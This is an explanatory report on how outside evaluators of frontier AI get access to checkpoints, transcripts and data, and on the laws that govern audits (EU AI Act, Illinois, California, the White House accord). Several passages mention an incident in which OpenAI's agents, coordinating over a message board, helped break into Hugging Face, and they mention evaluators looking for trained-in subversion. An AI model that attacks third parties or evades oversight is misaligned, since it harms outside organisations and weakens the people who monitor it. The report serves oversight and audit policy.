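METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to a list of access rights that other reviewers could reuse. In the first of its two parts, which covers the large training run, METR can sample the relevant checkpoints and read transcripts from training and testing, along with the records of OpenAI's monitoring for misbehaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The second part would assess the monitoring itself, following a proposal that METR published on October 14. OpenAI has agreed to this part only provisionally.

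This names the material and some of the operations, but a reviewer who asked another company for "the same access as METR" would still have a lot to negotiate. The Hugging Face investigation shows which details matter.

| Detail to agree on | What happened in the investigation |
|---|---|
| How to choose the transcripts | The first set left out most of the agents that had used the message board |
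| Timestamps | The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them |
| Speed | OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, then 400 million |
| Safety filters | Filters against hacking got in the way of the analysis until OpenAI turned them off |
| Use of the model under review | OpenAI had shut down the main model, so METR could not test its explanations on it |
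| Quotations | METR quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning in its private report, but could publish only 30 |

The speed limit may look like a minor technical matter, but it determines how many questions a reviewer can ask. Suppose the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, or 6.5 billion in total. At 40 million tokens a minute, having AI agents read all of them once takes

6,500 million ÷ 40 million = 162.5 minutes, or about 2.7 hours.

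At 400 million, it takes about 16 minutes. In two eight-hour days, the team could read everything about six times at the lower limit and 59 times at the higher one. Most investigations need many passes because the answers to one question suggest the next, so a reviewer with "full access" to the transcripts but only the lower limit would have had to rely on samples.

The word "relevant" also needs a definition. If a training run produced 500 checkpoints and the company supplied every fiftieth one, an unwanted behavior that appeared at checkpoint 205 and faded by 245 would fall between two samples. Giving the reviewer a list of every checkpoint and letting them choose would be better.

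The companies could do this without agreeing on what a safe model looks like. They could start with a common transcript format that records the exact checkpoint, the time of each action, the instructions the agent had received and any monitoring alarms. Apollo, METR and Transluce could then run the same analysis software at different companies, and a reviewer taking over from another wouldn't have to spend two of six days working out what the files meant.

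### Who decides what gets published

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators publish. Under the terms since announced, evaluators write their own conclusions, but the companies have a lot of influence over the evidence.

Redaction is the most common control and the easiest to justify. A company has good reason to remove a training method from a public report, and a reviewer can usually still say that something important is missing. METR begins its reports by briefly stating whether redactions affected its conclusions. This is useful, but readers have to accept METR's view of what was important. For example, companies removed some interesting supporting details from the *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR didn't note the removals because it didn't consider the details important enough.

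Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if the logs show it. Otherwise, OpenAI has to confirm it first. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

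The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, and protects employees who speak carelessly. But informal conversation is one of the main advantages of working on site. A company could keep a fact from coming out by declining to confirm it, and most readers wouldn't know how serious the missing fact was.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo's best argument for embedding was that some of the most serious risks come from models the public never sees, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public, though the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, after first raising them with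 its contact at OpenAI.

*Embedded Assessments* recommends tighter rules. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, the evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer would then have to say which recommendations it would adopt. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, and unresolved problems would go to the board. These last two steps matter because a developer can easily ignore a finding, even one published in full, if nobody has to respond to it.

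### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In December, Apollo complained publicly about its access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

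OpenAI has described the pilot more generously. It said Apollo would have access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with help from staff and computing power for its own tests. In its announcement, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" and "relevant training data" for the first stage.

Both descriptions could be accurate. A few checkpoints from one part of one run are "selected checkpoints", and the data used in that part is "relevant training data". OpenAI also divided Apollo's assessment into two stages, so the complaint may partly concern the first stage. But Apollo wants to test whether training ever rewarded subversion. A reviewer who saw one of a model's ten training stages and found no such reward couldn't rule out that the other nine had taught the model the behaviour.

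OpenAI does not appear to have kept Altman's promise so far. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the pilot as a whole, though he is glad it is happening and approves of the choice of partners. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. He hopes the pilot will lead to the broader access that Altman described. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to follow up with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

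Apollo could at least complain, because it had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without them, it would have had to stay silent or leave.

### The conditions in the September letter

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on what embedded evaluation should require. More than 100 people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions:

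1. **Independence.** Evaluators control their own reports. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Variety.** Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
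4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for unwelcome conclusions, and evaluators can count on funding even if they reach them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can see and use what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

Many signatories run or work for organisations that do evaluations, including Transluce, METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI, so they would benefit if companies adopted the letter's conditions. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, since most resemble rules that already apply to financial auditors, and some signatories are academics with no evaluation business to promote.

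OpenAI's pilot with Transluce meets some of the conditions. Transluce is unpaid, it has published the terms, it can take unresolved disputes to the board's committee, and OpenAI has signed agreements with three other organisations. But the pilot clearly fails the fifth condition. It also partly fails the third, because OpenAI can request the redaction of any non-public information and results on internal-only models can't be published at all. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much better on access, but Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information was also broader than the letter would allow.

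The fourth condition may be the hardest to satisfy, because a company can punish an evaluator just by not inviting it back, without having to sue.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

A company with limited time for reviewers could either let six people see nearly everything or give several hundred outside researchers better tools and free queries. The $400,000 of model use that METR received over six days would give 40 researchers $10,000 each.

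Many outside reviewers can make up for their lack of access if each has some chance of finding the problem. If ten researchers work independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That is slightly better than one embedded team with a 60% chance. Outsiders also try things that a small team wouldn't think of, in languages and professions it doesn't know. But if the evidence exists only in internal logs, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, adding more outsiders doesn't help. Similarly, in the experiments described earlier, more queries could replace deeper access only when the outputs contained the answer.

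Outside researchers are more independent than embedded teams. They can test a public model without an invitation and publish an embarrassing result without permission. An embedded team depends on its host for data, computers, working space and permission to return. METR says that during the Hugging Face investigation it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. A less open evaluator could feel the same pressure without disclosing it.

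Refusing payment helps, but somebody still has to fund the evaluator. Transluce received about a third of its 2025 revenue from personal donations by Anthropic employees. If many companies paid into a fund and none could choose who received the money, evaluators would depend less on any one company. They would still need a company's permission to enter its building.

Embedding also burdens the host, because evaluators on site may come across secrets unrelated to their work and busy engineers have to answer their questions. *Embedded Assessments* suggests standard contracts, a dedicated contact person, and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can work for a competitor. These burdens are modest for companies of this size, but they limit how many teams a company can host at once.

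Inside reviews are also much harder to repeat than published tests on public models, which anyone can rerun. To repeat the Hugging Face investigation, a second team would need OpenAI's permission, the same transcripts and similar computing power. It still couldn't query the main model, because OpenAI has deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted access. That is understandable for a system that helped attack another company, but it leaves METR's explanations untested.

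The companies could use embedded teams to check claims about training and internal use, and outsiders to check claims about publicly available products. The September letter similarly describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, not a replacement for it. To make an embedded team's work easier to check, a developer could keep an unaltered copy of everything the team saw and deposit a hash of it with someone outside the company. If a dispute like Apollo's arose later, the developer could let a second team examine the same files and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them.

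## What laws and pledges let reviewers demand

Embedded evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, but a law can give someone the right to see an artefact the company would rather keep private. As of December 2026, few laws do this for AI models, and those that do mostly give the right to governments or to auditors the companies choose.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Illinois audit law | White House accord |
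|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | National authorities, and approved assessors in some cases | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | An auditor hired by the developer | Nobody has a right to ask |
| For what | Documents, training and test data, and source code as a last resort | The model, source code and documents | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Left open |
| By what route | An API or other remote tools | An API or other technical means | The developer can insist on its own premises | Left open |
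| Confidentiality | Officials and assessors must protect trade secrets | The same | The developer can restrict notes and copies | Left open |
| Largest penalty | Depends on the breach and the country | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Start date | August 2, 2026 as passed, with a delay proposed | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2028 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

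Courts can also order a developer to open its data, as they have in copyright cases, but only for the parties to a lawsuit.

### Data and source code under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Verma and colleagues note that it also applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI there. The Act's most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or grades students.

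For these systems, Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, the regulators who check products on sale, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as their work requires it. Where appropriate, the developer must provide this access through an API or other remote-access tools. To get source code, the authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and first try checks based on the data and documents.

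Private reviewers can have similar rights if they are "notified bodies", independent organisations that EU countries approve to assess products before sale. Annex VII of the Act gives them access to the datasets and, if every other reasonable check has failed, to the trained model with its "relevant parameters", which would include the weights. But few developers will need a notified body, mainly those making some biometric systems or products such as medical devices that already needed outside assessment. Under Article 43, developers of high-risk systems in policing, employment and education assess themselves, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating systems in those fields, among others.

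The Act as passed applied most of its high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current consolidated text of the Act shows which dates apply.

Large language models usually fall under separate rules for "general-purpose" models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate such a model to investigate EU-wide risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fine. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which is the Act's clearest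 opening for outside evaluators of leading models.

Article 92 names the model and the source code but not the training data. A regulator therefore has a clearer right to the data behind a small hiring tool than to the data behind the language model the tool was built on. The Commission could try Article 91, which lets it demand documents and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A developer might answer that a description of the dataset is enough, but a description won't settle whether a particular book is in the data.

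Article 78 requires everyone involved in enforcing the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion rule is sensible, but it could leave a second reviewer with nothing to re-examine. To avoid this, an authority could keep a hash of each file it deletes and require the developer to keep the file.

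### What the public gets from Europe

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty began on August 2, 2025 for new models, but developers have until August 2, 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers list the main types of data, the names of large public datasets and the websites from which they collected text or images. A large company has to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took.

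If a developer collected material from 10 million domains, the summary would list one million of them, and an illustrator's small personal site would probably not be among them. Even if the site was listed, the summary wouldn't show which drawings the developer had kept after filtering. People can use the summary to start an inquiry, and it may be enough for a large publisher to confirm that a developer used its site, but it gives nobody a right to search the dataset.

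The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about access to models. For models that pose systemic risks, developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, those versions' written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. The code comes close to specifying part of an interface, because it names both what evaluators can access and how. But the access only has to be "adequate", which leaves much open to dispute.

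### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is the first state law to require outside audits of leading AI developers. A developer must be audited if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

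As training methods improve, that computing threshold could exclude developers of highly capable models. If the computing a model needs keeps halving every eight months, the estimated rate mentioned earlier, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model from January 2026 with about an eighth as many operations in January 2028, when the audits start. A developer that had never trained anything larger would then escape the duty.

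Each year, a developer covered by the act must hire a third party to check its compliance with Section 10. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and secures unreleased weights.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The act doesn't mention training data, checkpoints or an API, so what the auditor can demand depends on what the developer has promised. The auditor has a good claim to test logs if the developer promised in its plan to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, but meeting minutes might be enough if it promised only to "consider biological risks".

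Auditors have a better argument for access to the model itself. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says publicly that its model refuses almost all dangerous requests, an auditor could argue that checking the claim requires running the model, and perhaps a version without its refusal training. The developer could reply that its own test records are enough, and the act does not settle who would be right.

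The act's secrecy rules are well designed in one respect. A developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict notes and copying, and impose confidentiality, but the act doesn't list trade secrecy as a reason to withhold material the auditor needs. Other laws protect trade secrets more strongly. Fryc (2025), in *Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft"*, quotes a provision on risk assessments in California's privacy law under which nothing "shall require a business to divulge trade secrets".

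Auditors cannot enforce their access themselves. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping one could be less than the price of the audit. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the largest first fine would be 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for refusing access to a general-purpose model would be $600 million, or 3%.

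The auditor can also put pressure on the developer through its report. The right of access is part of Section 10, and the auditor checks compliance with that section, so refusing necessary access is a breach that the auditor must report if it is material. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact secrets, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. A company preparing to sell shares might fear that publicity more than the fine.

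The developer still picks the auditor. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. The act doesn't define that term, so it's unclear whether a consulting firm that hopes to sell the developer other services has a financial interest.

### Reporting laws and rules for auditors

Other state laws sound similar but require much less. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act make leading developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its plan.

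| Law | Developers must publish or report | Developers must hire an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | No |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | No |

In October 2026 the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* grouped Illinois with California and Virginia. All three have passed laws about auditing, but only Illinois's law gives an auditor access to anything.

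California passed two laws, both signed on September 9, 2026. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that no developer has to hire one. An audit can still help a developer who is sued over harm, because a judge or jury can consider it as evidence, though it isn't conclusive.

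According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer with an approved body's certificate had taken reasonable care. A later draft would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI models. The final law drops both ideas, and auditors who apply will propose their own tests and methods.

The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. During an audit, they can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company they are auditing. The AEF-1 checklist missed this kind of conflict when one of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic. An earlier draft of the law would also have banned auditors from taking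 such jobs for 12 months after the audit.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a voluntary safety review like METR's might fall outside the register.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether to create a framework for verification organisations and whether to license them. The state budgeted $25,000 for the study. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

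### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

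In that order, the auditors could start work a month before there are any standards to audit. The companies will also write those standards themselves. The commitments set no date for finishing an audit, and "hire an external auditor" could cover very different kinds of work. A company could meet the deadline by giving a team of engineers its checkpoints and training logs for six months, or by paying an accounting firm to confirm that a safety team exists.

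Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. In its present form, the accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own act only if the federal document requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those the act requires.

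Separately, in June Trump ordered officials to complete by August 1 a framework for voluntary government testing of models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies. Other companies would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised before the selected companies were briefed. Secrecy also stops other reviewers from copying anything useful in the framework, such as a standard way to connect to an unreleased model.

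Congress has three main proposals, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the most access by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a regulator could refuse to approve a model it couldn't examine properly. The FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. None of these plans would automatically help independent researchers, who would still need an invitation.

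### Who could write the missing specification

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have these, but Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. If the AI Evaluator Forum extended AEF-1 to cover file formats, permitted operations and response times, and auditors widely adopted it, they could present it as the best practice the act requires, without waiting for a new law.

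California offers a more official route through its agency, which must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Those engineers could agree on how to deliver a checkpoint or a set of transcripts. But the agency's task is to decide who qualifies as an auditor, so a technical specification from the working groups would not bind developers.

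The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems with standards on ten subjects, including data quality, logging and product assessment. Common logs would make a regulator's job easier, but a standard for their contents doesn't give anyone permission to query them. For general-purpose models, Article 92 of the Act requires the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations in further legislation, which would be the natural place to define an API for reviewers.

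ISO, the international standards body, has published a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and another for the bodies that certify companies against it. An auditor can use these to check whether a company has a process for approving training data, but neither defines an interface for searching that data.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, writes voluntary guidance that lawmakers often borrow. In 2025 it asked for comments on a planned standard for testing AI. Fryc urged NIST to define how much access auditors should get, because companies will otherwise tend to offer the bare minimum. He recommended giving auditors black-box access to the model and access to its training data, but not to its training procedure or architecture.

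A single rule like this would be easy to understand and would work for a copyright search or a test for discrimination, but it wouldn't let a reviewer re-run part of the training or fine-tune the model. A standard based on the claim under review would avoid this problem, though it would take longer to write.

### Using a right of access without an interface

Suppose it is 2028, and a developer's safety plan promises to remove instructions for making nerve agents from its training data. An Illinois auditor asks for the data, and the developer offers access at its office through a program that opens one document at a time.

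At one document a minute, the auditor can read only 9,600 documents in 20 eight-hour days, and a random sample of that size can't rule out rare content. With an index, the auditor could search the whole collection for hundreds of known passages in an afternoon. The developer has arguably opened its data in both cases, but the auditor can check the promise properly only with the index.

An API doesn't solve this by itself. If it sends 100 documents per request and allows one request a second, copying a billion documents takes

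1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days.

Even with the "remote access" that Article 74 describes, a European regulator would need almost four months just to collect the files. Allowing ten requests a second would cut that to under 12 days.

The laws settle some of what an interface needs. The EU rules cover permissions and suggest a route for access. Illinois lets the developer set many of the permissions. It also requires the reports that developers publish with new models to include machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, so that others can verify claims about the model. It doesn't specify a format for these summaries. None of these laws specifies which operations a reviewer can run on a dataset, or whether "the training data" means the data before or after filtering.

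One advantage of vague wording is that it can cover evidence nobody anticipated. A list of artefacts written in 2024 would probably have left out the message board that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face break-in, which became essential evidence. "All materials reasonably necessary" could cover it. A powerful regulator can also work out the details as it goes, by rejecting a useless file and threatening a large fine. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has much less power to do that, and so needs a specification more.

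A law could combine the two approaches by keeping the broad right and letting a regulator update a short technical annex every year. For the nerve-agent promise, the annex could require search over the complete dataset at each stage of training, a minimum speed, a published hash of the data, and a written answer to each request within five working days. It could also require the auditor's report to list every request the developer refused. Illinois already requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, so adding the refusals would take one more sentence in the law.
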